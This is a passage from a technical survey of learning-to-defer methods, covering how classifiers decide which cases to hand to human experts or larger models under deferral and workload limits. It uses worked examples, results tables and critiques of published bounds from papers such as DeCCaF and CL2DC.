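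4. Train the model further on the retained examples only.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. Mark each training example "defer" or "keep" according to the final ranking, and train a second network to predict these marks from the input. Choose its cutoff on separate data.

The last step is necessary because the differences depend on the correct label and the expert's answer, which aren't available when a new case arrives. In practice, the algorithm sorts the examples within each small training batch, which adds little computation to ordinary training.

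If the loss is smooth and the training steps are small enough, each round reduces the system loss on the training data until the process settles, possibly on a poor solution. For example, suppose the simple model above is used on patients of whom 40% have a true value of 0 and 60% have a true value of 10. The expert predicts the high values perfectly but has an average squared error of 10 on the low ones, and at most 60% of patients can be handed to the expert.

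The model starts by predicting 6, the overall mean. The expert's advantage is then 26 on the low values and 16 on the high ones, so the algorithm defers all the low values and some of the high ones. The model trains on the remaining high values and learns to predict 10. It then has no error on the high values and a large error on the low ones, so the split between model and expert never changes. The system loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the model predicted 0 and the expert took all the high values, the loss would be zero.

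Okati and colleagues also prove a bound for convex losses, which have no local minima when the deferral rule is fixed. In the long run, the system loss exceeds the best possible by at most

4H²Λ_max / (Λ_min² (1 − b)²)

H is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the parameters, and the loss's curvature lies between Λ_min and Λ_max. The bound grows with the limit because the model trains on fewer examples. Compared with a limit of zero, the bound is 1.6 times as large at a 20% limit and 25 times as large at 80%.

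This bound, which Okati and colleagues describe as a global convergence guarantee, shows almost nothing about the algorithm, because every model of the given type satisfies it, trained or not. Let D be the distance between any such model's parameters and the best ones. With the best deferral rule held fixed, the excess loss is at least (1 − b)Λ_min D²/2 because of the curvature, and at most HD. So D is at most 2H/(Λ_min(1 − b)), and the excess loss is at most 2H²/(Λ_min(1 − b)), which is at most half the theorem's bound. The guarantee of improvement in each round is therefore the useful one.

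### Results on tweets and galaxies

Okati and colleagues used 24,783 tweets, each labelled by three to five people, for the content-moderation experiment, and 10,000 images, each labelled by at least 30 people, for the galaxy experiment. At limits of 40% and above, the models reached a much lower training loss because they had fewer cases to fit. The results then depended more on how well the second network reproduced the deferral decisions.

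On both datasets, the triage algorithm had the lowest test error across all limits, but this doesn't show that it was better at a particular limit, such as 20%. The most informative comparison is with one of the four competing methods, which trained the model on all the cases and then fitted a deferral rule in the same way. This comparison isolates the effect of training the model only on the cases it keeps.

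*Who Should Predict?* later tested the method with each system setting its own deferral rate, and it did less well. On the same tweets, the triage system was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 92.6% for a system that deferred the model's least confident cases. The original experiments used several human answers per case to estimate how often people would be right. The later tests provided only one, so the algorithm could compare only whether the model and that person happened to be right.

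### What "defer" and "keep" labels leave out

Charusaie and Samadi prove that this kind of comparison can discard information that the best rule needs. Suppose a method marks a training example "defer" if only the expert was right, and "keep" otherwise. The table shows two populations in which all inputs look the same, so the system must treat every case alike.

| Outcome | Mark | Population 1 | Population 2 |
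|---|---|---|---|
| Only the expert is right | Defer | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Only the model is right | Keep | 2/3 | 0 |
| Both are right | Keep | 0 | 1/3 |
| Both are wrong | Keep | 0 | 1/3 |
| **Model's error rate** | | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Expert's error rate** | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A third of the examples are marked "defer" in both populations, so a network trained on these marks would learn the same rule for both. But the model should answer in the first population and the expert in the second. Choosing the wrong one doubles the error rate from 1/3 to 2/3. Charusaie and Samadi prove that every deterministic way of assigning the marks has this problem for some pair of populations.

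More data doesn't help, because the marks are the same in both populations, but recording more detail does. If the only limit is on deferrals, it is enough to record the difference between the two losses: 1 if only the expert was right, −1 if only the model was right, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is the expert advantage, which is −1/3 in the first population and 1/3 in the second.

The result applies to step 6 of the triage algorithm, but the severity of the problem depends on the data. If the input nearly determines the correct label and many people have judged each case, the measured differences are close to the true advantages, so most of the marks are correct. The marks still don't record the size of the advantage, so a new limit requires new marks as well as a new model.

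### Estimating the probabilities first

Charusaie and Samadi instead post-process estimated probabilities. To meet a limit on deferrals, their method estimates the probability of each class, p(y | x), and the probability that the expert is right, P(M = Y | x). It then sets the cutoff on a second sample, much like the plug-in method for abstention, so changing the limit requires only a new cutoff.

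They prove that, with high probability, a rule that respects the limit on n sample cases has a true deferral rate at most O(√(log n / n)) above the limit. As with abstention, the second sample needs no labels if the deferral rate is the only constraint, and the exact binomial margin also works.

Their bound on the loss of accuracy is less useful. It includes the term

4√(2(δ₀ + Kδ₁) / (γC))

where δ₀ is the largest error in the estimated probabilities, δ₁ is the largest error in the estimated use of the limit, and K bounds the size of the multiplier. The constants γ and C describe how sharply the deferral rate responds to the cutoff. For a deferral limit, δ₁ is zero, because each deferral uses a known amount of the limit. If γ and C are both 1, an error of 0.01 in the probabilities adds 0.57 to the bound, which is more than half of all decisions.

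A direct argument gives a much smaller figure for this case. If each probability is within 0.01 of the truth, the estimated accuracy of any rule is within one percentage point of its true accuracy. The rule with the highest estimated accuracy is therefore at most two points less accurate than the best rule with the same deferral limit. The theorem also covers constraints that the developer has to estimate, such as fairness. Charusaie and Samadi's experiments tested fairness constraints but not a deferral limit.

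Post-processing treats the estimated probabilities as the target, so it gives up the possible gain from training a simple model on its own share.

### Exact optimisation for linear rules

Early work by De and colleagues treated the problem as choosing which training examples to give to people, with ridge regression or a support vector machine handling the rest. They showed that the benefit of the choice is approximately submodular, meaning roughly that each further example handed over tends to help less. Maximising such a function is easier than searching every subset. But the choice covers only the training examples, so new cases need a separate rule.

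*Who Should Predict?* instead searches for a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule together, the problem it proves to be hard. The proof uses an expert who always answers "no", so the system can answer "yes" only where the deferral rule keeps the case and the classifier predicts "yes". Those inputs lie on the right side of two linear boundaries, and finding two such boundaries from examples is known to be hard.

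Worst-case hardness doesn't rule out solving problems of moderate size. The paper writes the training problem as a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and the objective and constraints are linear. For each example i, the unknown rᵢ is 1 if the system defers it, and tᵢ is 1 if the classifier is wrong. The known value eᵢ is 1 if the expert is wrong. The programme is to

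minimise Σ (φᵢ + rᵢ · eᵢ) subject to φᵢ ≥ tᵢ − rᵢ and φᵢ ≥ 0

The term φᵢ counts the classifier's error only if the system doesn't defer. It replaces the product (1 − rᵢ)tᵢ, which would make the objective quadratic. Further constraints tie tᵢ and rᵢ to the two linear rules. For the classifier, with weights w and labels yᵢ of 1 or −1, the constraint is

K · tᵢ ≥ γ − yᵢ(w · xᵢ)

where γ is a small margin and K is a large constant. If the classifier is wrong, the right-hand side is positive and tᵢ has to be 1. If it is right by at least the margin, tᵢ can be 0, and minimising the objective makes it 0.

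The deferral limit β takes a single extra line:

Σ rᵢ / n ≤ β

The solver then chooses both rules subject to the limit. With two classes, 1,000 examples and 30 features, the programme has 2,000 binary variables, 1,060 continuous variables and 4,000 constraints, plus one for the limit. Running time grows with the number of examples, which is the main obstacle to solving larger problems.

In a test with 1,000 noisy artificial examples, the best achievable error was 7.5%. The programme's error on new data was 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method. This test had no deferral limit. The extra line limits deferrals only on the training sample, so a developer should still check the deferral rate on new inputs and shift the rule's cutoff if necessary.

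### Training without a limit and moving the cutoff

For neural networks, developers more often train without a limit and then choose a cutoff that gives the right deferral rate. Most such methods use a consistent surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it with unlimited data and an unrestricted model also minimises the system's true error.

Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) introduced a widely used loss of this kind. The network has one output for each class and one for deferral, which together sum to 1. If s_y is the output for the true class and s_D the output for deferral, the loss is

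−log s_y − 1{expert is right} · log s_D

At an input x, let q(x) be the probability that the expert is right. The total weight on the outputs is then 1 + q(x), and the loss is lowest when each output is proportional to its weight:

s_y = p(y | x) / (1 + q(x)) and s_D = q(x) / (1 + q(x))

Deferring when s_D is the largest output is therefore the best rule without a limit. Under a limit, the system should rank cases by the expert advantage, q(x) − max p(y | x), but the obvious scores can rank them differently. Okati and colleagues tested this loss using the difference between s_D and the largest class output, which in the ideal case equals the advantage divided by 1 + q(x). The system could instead use the difference between the network's raw outputs, before it converts them to probabilities. In the ideal case, this ranks cases by the ratio q(x)/max p(y | x).

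The four-group example with a fallible expert shows the effect at a 30% limit.

| Ranking by | B | C | D | Order of deferral | System error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert advantage | 0.080 | 0.200 | 0.050 | C, B, D | 8.5% |
| Difference in outputs | 0.040 | 0.103 | 0.031 | C, B, D | 8.5% |
| Ratio of outputs | 1.089 | 1.267 | 1.091 | C, D, B | 8.8% |

The ratio puts D ahead of B because both probabilities are low in D, so a small difference between them looks large. The difference in outputs gives the right order here but has a milder form of the same bias. A developer can avoid the problem by ranking cases by

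(s_D − max s_y) / (1 − s_D)

which equals the expert advantage exactly when the outputs are ideal. With this score and a correct treatment of ties, moving the cutoff recovers the constrained optimum at every limit.

It fails if the model cannot fit every case well. Training without a limit then fits the model to the cases it would answer if the expert had unlimited time. Suppose training can produce either the original model or a specialised one that errs on 1% of cases in A, 20% in B, 40% in C and 60% in D.

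| Model | No limit: defer B, C and D | 20% limit: defer C |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| Specialised | 6.0% | 13.4% |

Without a limit, the specialised model is better, because the expert handles everything except A. Under a 20% limit, the model has to answer B and D as well. Deferring C is still the best rule for this model, so no cutoff can make up for the loss in performance.

The loss in *Who Should Predict?* makes this kind of specialisation easier. It is −2 log(s_y + 1{expert is right} · s_D), so when the expert is right, the network can put probability on either the true class or deferral without penalty. If the chosen type of model includes a perfect pair of classifier and deferral rule for the data, minimising this loss finds such a pair. Mozannar and Sontag's loss does not guarantee this. But the classifier may do badly on cases the network would defer, so the paper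 adds an ordinary classification loss over all cases, similar to SelectiveNet's auxiliary head. This term should have more weight under a tight limit.

The table gives system accuracy when each method set its own deferral rate. "Separate estimates" means one model classifies and another predicts whether the expert will be right. The method in the last column ranks cases without considering the expert.

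| Dataset | New loss | Mozannar and Sontag's loss | Separate estimates | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data with a perfect linear solution | 97.9% | 89.1% | 91.8% | 88.2% |
| Tweets | 92.4% | 91.3% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Photographs with heavy noise | 75.5% | 70.7% | 74.3% | 75.6% |
| Chest X-rays (airspace opacity) | 91.3% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 89.9% |

Joint training helped greatly when a simple model had to divide the work with the expert. On the real datasets in the table, the simpler methods either achieved the best result or came within about 1.5 percentage points of it. *Who Should Predict?* recommends trying separate estimates first.

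### Penalties during training and post-hoc rules

A developer could try to avoid the mismatch by training with a penalty for each deferral and raising the penalty until the deferral rate meets the limit, but this can weaken the classifier. According to *When More Experts Hurt* (2026), a penalty adds a redundant form of label smoothing to the standard surrogate losses, so some of the training weight goes to wrong classes.

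Mozannar and Sontag's general loss weights each option by how far its penalty falls below the largest penalty. Suppose there are 100 classes, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and deferring adds 0.1 to any penalty for expert error. When the expert is wrong, deferral has a penalty of 1.1, so the true class gets a weight of 1.1 and each of the 99 wrong classes gets 0.1. The true class still has the highest weight, but it has only a tenth of the total. The smaller gap between its share and the others' makes it easier for a network trained on limited data to confuse it with another class.

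Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc estimators for learning to defer to an expert*, avoid this by first training the classifier with an ordinary loss, then keeping it fixed and training a deferral function on top of it. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, calls this the two-stage setting and proves that suitable second-stage losses are consistent.

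Post-hoc training suits a system whose limit changes often. The classifier doesn't depend on the limit, so its answers on non-deferred cases stay reliable when the expert has less time. If the deferral function estimates the expert advantage, the developer can choose the cutoff from unlabelled cases and change it without retraining. However, the classifier never learns to specialise, so a small model may not achieve the kind of gain that Okati and colleagues found.

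### Cascades with a limit on calls

The expert can also be a larger model, in which case the limit caps the fraction of inputs sent to it. Suppose the smaller model uses 1 unit of compute per input and the larger one uses 20. Running the larger model on every input would use 20 units per input, while a 20% limit reduces the average to 5, with 1 for the smaller model and 4 for the larger. The system has to decide whether to defer before it calls the larger model, since running both on every input would save nothing.

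Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore train post-hoc rules that estimate the larger model's advantage from the smaller model's outputs. Such rules can help when the smaller model's confidence is a poor indicator of when to defer. But if those outputs contain little information about when the larger model will be right, the learned rule may still rank cases by confidence.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* instead trains a small network to distinguish between two weighted copies of the training set, one for each model. Each example is weighted by exp(−loss/γ), using that model's loss on the example. With γ = 0.5 and a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, an example gets a weight of 1 if the model answers correctly and 0.14 if it doesn't. The rule defers inputs that look more typical of the larger model's copy, and the developer sets the cutoff to match a target deferral percentage.

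With equal values of γ for both models, this score also ranks cases by a ratio. In the four-group example, it defers C, B and D in the right order at γ = 0.5, but puts D before B at γ = 0.25. The paper proves that the method can be exactly consistent if the two models have suitably different values of γ, but the right values depend on the penalty for deferral. A limit corresponds to a penalty that the developer doesn't know in advance, and changing γ requires retraining.

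The paper tested one trained score at all deferral rates, using image classifiers of different sizes on CIFAR-100 and on medical images. With clean data, all the methods performed similarly. The differences appeared when some training labels were wrong, some classes were rare, or the larger model was a specialist in certain classes:

- The density-ratio method was usually the best or second best.
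- Ranking by the smaller model's confidence failed badly on skin images with a specialist larger model. An existing two-stage loss failed there too.
- A rule that estimated the difference in correctness directly did best in some tests but failed on tissue images with a specialist, perhaps because it overfitted.

On the tissue images, the two-stage loss did well at deferral rates below about 30% but did worse than the density-ratio method at higher rates. A developer with a fixed cap on calls should therefore compare methods at that cap.

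### Limits on expert queries during training

A budget can also apply to the expert answers used in training. Training a deferral rule usually requires the expert's answer on every example, which is expensive if the expert is a person or a large model. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of these answers, but it doesn't limit how often the finished system defers.

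Their method assumes that the correct labels are already known and asks at most one expert about each example. It picks the expert at random, then queries them with a probability that is high if the deferral rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. It weights each answer by one divided by the probability of collecting it, so that the estimated loss is unbiased. If one of the candidate rules has zero surrogate loss, the number of queries grows roughly as the square root of the number of examples, under some further conditions.

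In tests on ten datasets, the new method was about as accurate as one that asks every expert about every example. It used 35% to 40% as many queries on two-class problems and less than 30% as many on problems with more classes. Much of this reduction comes from asking only one expert at a time, and the rest comes from choosing which examples to ask about. The experiments used one simulated expert per class, so asking one random expert about each example would already reduce the number of queries to 50% with two classes and to 4% with 26.

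## Several experts with separate workload limits

When a system defers to a team, each member usually has their own limit. A clinic that can review 20% of its scans might have two doctors who can each read 10%. The system then has to choose which cases to defer and who gets each one. It can't make these choices one case at a time, because the best person for one case may be more useful on another.

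### Three cases and two experts

Suppose three cases arrive and each of two experts has time for only one. The model can answer any number of them. The table gives the probability of an error.

| Case | Model | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 40% | 5% | 35% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 25% |

A greedy system takes the cases in order of arrival and gives each one to the most accurate decision-maker who still has time. Expert 1 gets case 1, expert 2 gets case 2 and the model answers case 3, for 0.05 + 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.70 expected errors. A system that considers all three cases together gives case 1 to expert 2 and case 2 to expert 1, for 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.43 expected errors. Expert 2 is slightly worse than expert 1 on case 1, but this assignment frees expert 1 for case 2, where expert 2 would hardly improve on the model.

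Assigning the case with the largest expert advantage first is the best rule for a single expert, but it can also fail when there are several. Suppose expert 2's error on case 2 is 7% instead of 35%. Expert 1 still has the largest advantage on case 2, so the rule makes the same assignment as before, with 0.43 expected errors. Giving case 2 to expert 2 and case 3 to expert 1 would reduce this to 0.37.

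### A price for each expert's time

The best rule is nevertheless simple if each person's accuracy on each kind of case is known. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, study a set of agents, human or machine, who must each receive a fixed share of the cases. Let μ_a(x) be the probability that agent a is right on case x. They prove that there are constants λ_a such that the best rule gives x to the agent with the highest value of

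μ_a(x) − λ_a

Each λ_a is the shadow price of that agent's time. If the limits are caps and the model has no cap, λ_a is zero for the model and positive for an expert only if that expert's cap binds. With one expert, the assignment rule reduces to the cutoff on expert advantage.

In the original three-case example, penalties of 0.25 for expert 1 and 0.08 for expert 2 produce the joint assignment. The table shows each expert's advantage over the model minus that expert's penalty.

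| Case | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.04 | Expert 2 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.03 | Expert 1 |
| 3 | −0.05 | −0.03 | Model |

Separate limits can reduce accuracy compared with a single limit of the same total size. In the four-group example, the expert took all of group C under a 20% limit, and system error was 9.3%. Suppose this expert can take only 10% of cases, and a colleague who errs on 4% of B, 15% of C and 40% of D can take another 10%. The best plan then splits C evenly between them, and system error rises to 10.3%. The cases in C all look alike, so the per-case penalties for using each expert can't determine which cases go to whom, and the system needs a rule for breaking ties.

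Wu and colleagues distinguish separate workload limits from a spending budget. Under a budget, a cheap and accurate agent could take every case, but a limit on that agent's workload rules this out.

### DeCCaF: assigning a batch of fraud alerts

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, solve the assignment problem for one batch of cases at a time. Their method, DeCCaF, has three parts:

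1. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent.
2. A "human expertise model" takes the features of a case and the identity of an analyst, and estimates the probability that this analyst would decide correctly.
3. A solver chooses the assignment for the whole batch.

The second part needs only one analyst's opinion on each past case. Earlier methods generally required every expert to have judged every training case, which is rare in practice. Sharing one model across the team also helps when each analyst has made few past decisions.

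For a batch b, let A_ij be 1 if case i goes to option j and 0 otherwise. The options are the two automatic answers and the analysts. If H_bj is the number of cases analyst j can take, the solver has to

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ P(correct | xᵢ, j) · A_ij

subject to Σⱼ A_ij = 1 for each case and Σᵢ A_ij = H_bj for each analyst

The paper prints this as a minimisation, but its text describes a maximum. The second constraint can also set a cap instead of an exact number.

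Alves and colleagues use a constraint programming solver, a general tool for combinatorial problems, and stop it after 60 seconds because running it longer didn't significantly improve the results. They warn that solution times can grow exponentially. However, the problem as stated is a transportation problem, which ordinary linear programming solves exactly and quickly. Every case uses one unit of an analyst's capacity, so the knapsack difficulty doesn't arise.

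An additional constraint can make the problem harder. *Robust Batch-Level Query Routing for Large Language Models* (2026) assigns batches of queries to language models, with a capacity limit for each model and a budget for the whole batch. Because of the budget, the problem has to be solved as an integer programme, though this added no significant running time in the paper's tests.

### Unequal costs for misses and false alarms

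Accepting a fraudulent application (a miss) usually does more harm than rejecting a legitimate one (a false alarm). Let a miss cost 1 and a false alarm cost c. DeCCaF weights each training example by the cost of misclassifying it, so fraudulent applications get weight 1 and legitimate ones get weight c. Its models then estimate a cost-weighted probability of a correct decision, P̃. Without workload limits, picking the option with the highest P̃ minimises the expected cost of each case.

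Under workload limits, the cases compete for the same analysts, so the size of the saving matters too. If p is the probability of fraud, the expected cost of an option is

(p + c(1 − p)) · (1 − P̃)

The printed objective sums P̃ but omits the first factor. Suppose c = 0.057 and an analyst has time for only one of two cases. The analyst would raise P̃ by 0.20 on a case with a 5% chance of fraud and by 0.10 on a case with a 50% chance. The printed objective favours the first case, but the expected saving is 0.021 on the first and 0.053 on the second. Multiplying P̃ by the missing factor would correct this, and the classifier already supplies the estimate of p needed to do so.

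### Results with nine synthetic analysts

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of artificial applications for bank accounts, modelled on real ones. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these between a classifier and nine simulated analysts. The analysts' error rates depended on the features of the application and on the first model's score. Training used about 2,900 past decisions per analyst.

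The main competitor, one-vs-all, trains a separate model for each analyst. It gives each alert to the analyst who seems most likely to be right, or to the next best if that analyst has reached their limit. The table shows the average loss per 100 cases, where a miss counts as a loss of 1. The first column is the share of legitimate applications that the first model flagged.

| Flagged | Cost of a false alarm | Classifier only | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
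|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The paper reports an average cost reduction of 8.4% but does not name the baseline. The baseline is probably one-vs-all, since the rounded costs in the table are on average 9% lower than for that method, 13% lower than for random assignment and 25% lower than for the classifier alone.

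Alves and colleagues credit the gain over one-vs-all to modelling the analysts together. But one-vs-all also assigns cases greedily, while DeCCaF assigns the whole batch jointly. The two methods were about equally good at predicting which decisions would be right, so much of the gain may come from the assignment. Running the one-vs-all estimates through DeCCaF's solver would separate the two effects.

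When false alarms carried the smallest penalty, both methods ranked the analysts' decisions worse than chance. DeCCaF could still improve results by choosing well which alerts to leave to the classifier, but in the first row of the table it beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 test runs.

The design also limits how far the results generalize. The analysts were simulated, and all 25 runs in a scenario used the same team, so the runs are not independent evidence. The classifier had to handle about a tenth of the alerts and each analyst another tenth. In a real system, the classifier could handle as many as necessary, and deciding whether to defer each alert would matter more.

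Joint assignment can also distort how an employer judges its analysts. If the best analyst gets the hardest cases, their measured accuracy falls. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide data for retraining.

### Probabilistic learning to defer

A second approach is to train a network to spread the work, so that it can assign each new case immediately. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) use a gating network that gives the classifier and each expert a probability g_m(x) of receiving case x. They train it by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating unobserved quantities and fitting the model to those estimates.

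One unobserved quantity is which option should handle each training case. The method calculates a responsibility for each option:

q_i(m) ∝ g_m(xᵢ) · P(option m gives the correct label yᵢ)

If an expert has not labelled a case, a network trained on that expert's other answers supplies the probability. The gating network then learns to reproduce the responsibilities.

To control workloads, the method first adjusts the responsibilities so that each option's average lies between a lower and an upper bound. Among all sets that meet the bounds, it picks the one closest to the original, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The solution has the form

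q̃_i(m) ∝ q_i(m) · exp(−π_m)

where π_m acts as a price for option m. Suppose an expert's responsibility is 0.8 on half the cases and 0.6 on the others, and the classifier has the rest. To bring the expert's average down from 0.7 to 0.5, the method multiplies the expert's odds by 0.41 on every case, which gives 0.62 and 0.38. The expert still has the larger share where the original responsibility was higher.

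The table shows how much equal workloads reduce performance on Chaoyang, a set of colon tissue images labelled by pathologists, when half of each pathologist's labels were missing from training. The headings give each decision-maker's own accuracy.

| Target coverage | Expert workloads | Expert 1 (91%) | Expert 2 (87%) | Expert 3 (99%) | Classifier (82%) | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
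| 50% | Uncontrolled | 31.3% | 14.9% | – | 53.8% | 90.13% |
| 50% | Equal | 24.9% | 20.4% | – | 54.7% | 89.69% |
| 25% | Uncontrolled | 16.5% | 12.1% | 46.3% | 25.1% | 97.42% |
| 25% | Equal | 26.5% | 23.1% | 26.4% | 24.1% | 96.35% |

Nguyen and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy small enough to justify sharing the work evenly. At 25% coverage, though, the system's error rate rises from 2.6% to 3.7%, or about 40% more errors. The correct labels are the majority vote of the same three pathologists, so the third expert's 99% accuracy partly reflects their own vote.

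On MiceBone, a set of microscopy images with eight annotators of similar accuracy, equal workloads improved the results overall. Without workload limits, the system sent more images to the annotator who had done best on the training data, but that advantage didn't carry over to new images.

The method also works fairly well when some of the experts' labels are missing. On CIFAR-100 with two simulated experts, accuracy averaged over all coverages was 75.4% with complete labels. With 70% of each expert's labels missing, it fell to 71.2%, compared with 67.7% for the best competing method. However, the method needs a separate network for each expert, so training takes a lot of computation for large teams.

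The bounds apply within each small batch of training examples. On Chaoyang with two experts and 30% of labels missing, average accuracy was 90.5% with batches of 100 and 87.6% with batches of 20. Like small daily quotas, small batches probably lower accuracy because they force the same division of work on easy and hard batches.

### CL2DC: combining the model and an expert

*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, adds a third way to handle a case, which is to combine the model's prediction with an expert's. With M experts, its method, CL2DC, chooses among 2M + 1 options: the model alone, any one expert alone, or the model combined with any one expert. A small network makes the combined decision from the model's class probabilities and the expert's label.

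A gating network gives each option a probability. Training minimises the average loss over the options, weighted by these probabilities, plus a penalty for too little coverage:

β_k · max(0, ε − ḡ)²

Here ε is the target coverage and ḡ is the average probability of using the model alone. The penalty has the same form as SelectiveNet's, but its weight β_k grows as training proceeds, so the first rounds can mainly improve accuracy and the later ones coverage.

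As with SelectiveNet, training can settle at a coverage slightly below the target. Penalties can also be hard to tune. When Nguyen and colleagues tried a fixed-weight penalty with a 20% coverage target on CIFAR-100, a weight of 1 led to zero coverage and a weight of 50 led to full coverage.

*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* compares CL2DC with earlier methods by training all of them with the same coverage constraint, at targets from 0% to 80%. The last two columns show accuracy averaged over all coverages.

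| Dataset | Experts | Model alone (100% coverage) | Best earlier method | CL2DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3 simulated | 73.4% | 81.2% | 88.9% |
| Skin lesions | 2 simulated | 78.1% | 90.2% | 91.5% |
| Galaxies | 2 simulated | 85.2% | 92.7% | 93.6% |
| Chaoyang | 3 human | 72.7% | 87.9% | 88.9% |
| MiceBone | 8 human | 78.1% | 82.5% | 85.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 3 human | 85.4% | 90.1% | 91.5% |

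CL2DC's lead is largest on CIFAR-100, where choosing the right expert matters a great deal because each simulated expert was always right on about a third of the broad categories and wrong half the time on the others. On the galaxy dataset, removing the option to combine answers lowered CL2DC's average to 92.4%, slightly below the best earlier method, so its lead there depends on that option.

CL2DC limits the team's total workload but not any one person's. On Chaoyang, it learned to pick the pathologist who was 99% accurate, which is the concentration of work that Nguyen and colleagues try to prevent. *DeferredSeg* (2026), a system for outlining structures in medical images, uses a training penalty to discourage workloads outside a lower and an upper bound for each expert.

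### What each approach guarantees in use

Batch assignment keeps every expert within their workload limit, even when poor accuracy estimates make the decisions worse. Like a per-batch quota, it delays decisions.

Enforcing a workload limit during training does not guarantee that the limit will hold on new cases. In the Chaoyang test with three experts, the gating network sent the first expert 26.5% of the 2,139 test images instead of the target 25%, about 31 images too many. If the mix of cases changes after training, the workloads can move further from their targets.

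CL2DC also has a gap between training and use. Its penalty controls the average probability of choosing the model, but the finished system always takes the option with the highest probability. If the probability is 0.4 for the model and 0.6 for one expert on every case, training meets a 40% coverage target exactly, but the system sends every case to the expert. To detect this problem, a developer should count the system's actual decisions, because the paper's check on new galaxy images compares the target with the average probability and would miss it.

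The plug-in method sets its cutoff using earlier unlabelled cases, so it doesn't need all the test cases in advance. Both papers on training with limits object that setting a cutoff after training does require them, which is true of ranking a complete test set. The plug-in approach also works for a team. Given estimates of everyone's accuracy, the developer can find each λ_a from a sample of past cases and then assign each new case as it arrives. The resulting workloads will match the limits only approximately, so each expert's limit needs a safety margin, as a single limit does.

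### When an expert is absent

DeCCaF can handle an absence without retraining, because it uses the workload limits only when the solver runs. The clinic sets the absent person's capacity to zero and solves the batch again. This is better than passing that person's cases to the model. In the second version of the three-case example, expert 2 had case 2 and expert 1 had case 3. If expert 2 is away and the model takes over case 2, the expected number of errors rises from 0.37 to 0.70. Solving again moves expert 1 to case 2, and the expected number rises only to 0.55.

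A gating network is trained for a particular division of work among the experts. If one expert is absent, the developer can block that expert and let the network pick its next choice, but nothing then keeps the others within their limits. For example, if three experts each take 25% of cases and one is absent, splitting that expert's cases evenly between the other two raises their shares to 37.5% each.

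The model may also have to answer cases that normally go to people, which is why Alves and colleagues argue against training the classifier and the deferral rule together. This objection applies to CL2DC, which gives the classifier's errors less weight on cases it is likely to hand over. It applies much less to probabilistic learning to defer, where the classifier trains on the correct label of every case.

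Replacing an expert is harder than covering an absence, because the system has no data on the newcomer. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) propose a method that can add a new expert without training. The model produces a set of plausible labels for each case and answers if the set contains only one. Otherwise, the case goes to the expert who has been most accurate at telling those labels apart. On skin lesions, 140 answers from each expert were enough to estimate this accuracy. The method has no workload limits and would send case after case to the same person, but its accuracy estimates could be used in a batch assignment.

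## Cases that arrive over time

Many systems have to decide whether to defer each case before the next one arrives. A fixed cutoff makes this possible, but it doesn't account for how many cases the expert has already taken, how many are waiting or how tired the expert is. A system can use all three to decide what to defer next.

### A cutoff that follows the deferral rate

A long-run limit can be met by raising the cutoff after each deferral and lowering it after each case the model answers. Wu and colleagues do this with a "virtual queue", a running count of how far an expert is ahead of their permitted share. For one expert with a limit δ, and a model with no workload limit, the update after each case is

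Q ← max(0, Q + I − δ)

where I is 1 if the system deferred the case and 0 if it didn't. The system defers the next case if the expert advantage a(x) exceeds ηQ. The product ηQ is therefore the cutoff, and η sets the size of its steps.

The table shows this update applied to the four-group example with a fallible expert. With a 20% limit and η = 0.1, each deferral raises the cutoff by 0.08, and each case that isn't deferred lowers it by 0.02.

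| Case | Group | Expert advantage | Cutoff | Decision | Next cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.08 | 0.00 | Defer | 0.08 |
| 2 | C | 0.20 | 0.08 | Defer | 0.16 |
| 3 | B | 0.08 | 0.16 | Model | 0.14 |
| 4 | A | −0.03 | 0.14 | Model | 0.12 |
| 5 | C | 0.20 | 0.12 | Defer | 0.20 |
| 6 | D | 0.05 | 0.20 | Model | 0.18 |
| 7 | C | 0.20 | 0.18 | Defer | 0.26 |
| 8 | C | 0.20 | 0.26 | Model | 0.24 |

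The system defers half of these cases, but it never defers once Q reaches 2. Q therefore stays below 2.8, and deferrals over any stretch of cases exceed the 20% limit by fewer than 2.8 cases. On a day with 500 cases, the expert gets at most 102, whatever the mix of cases. With a fixed cutoff, chance alone would often push the number above 102.

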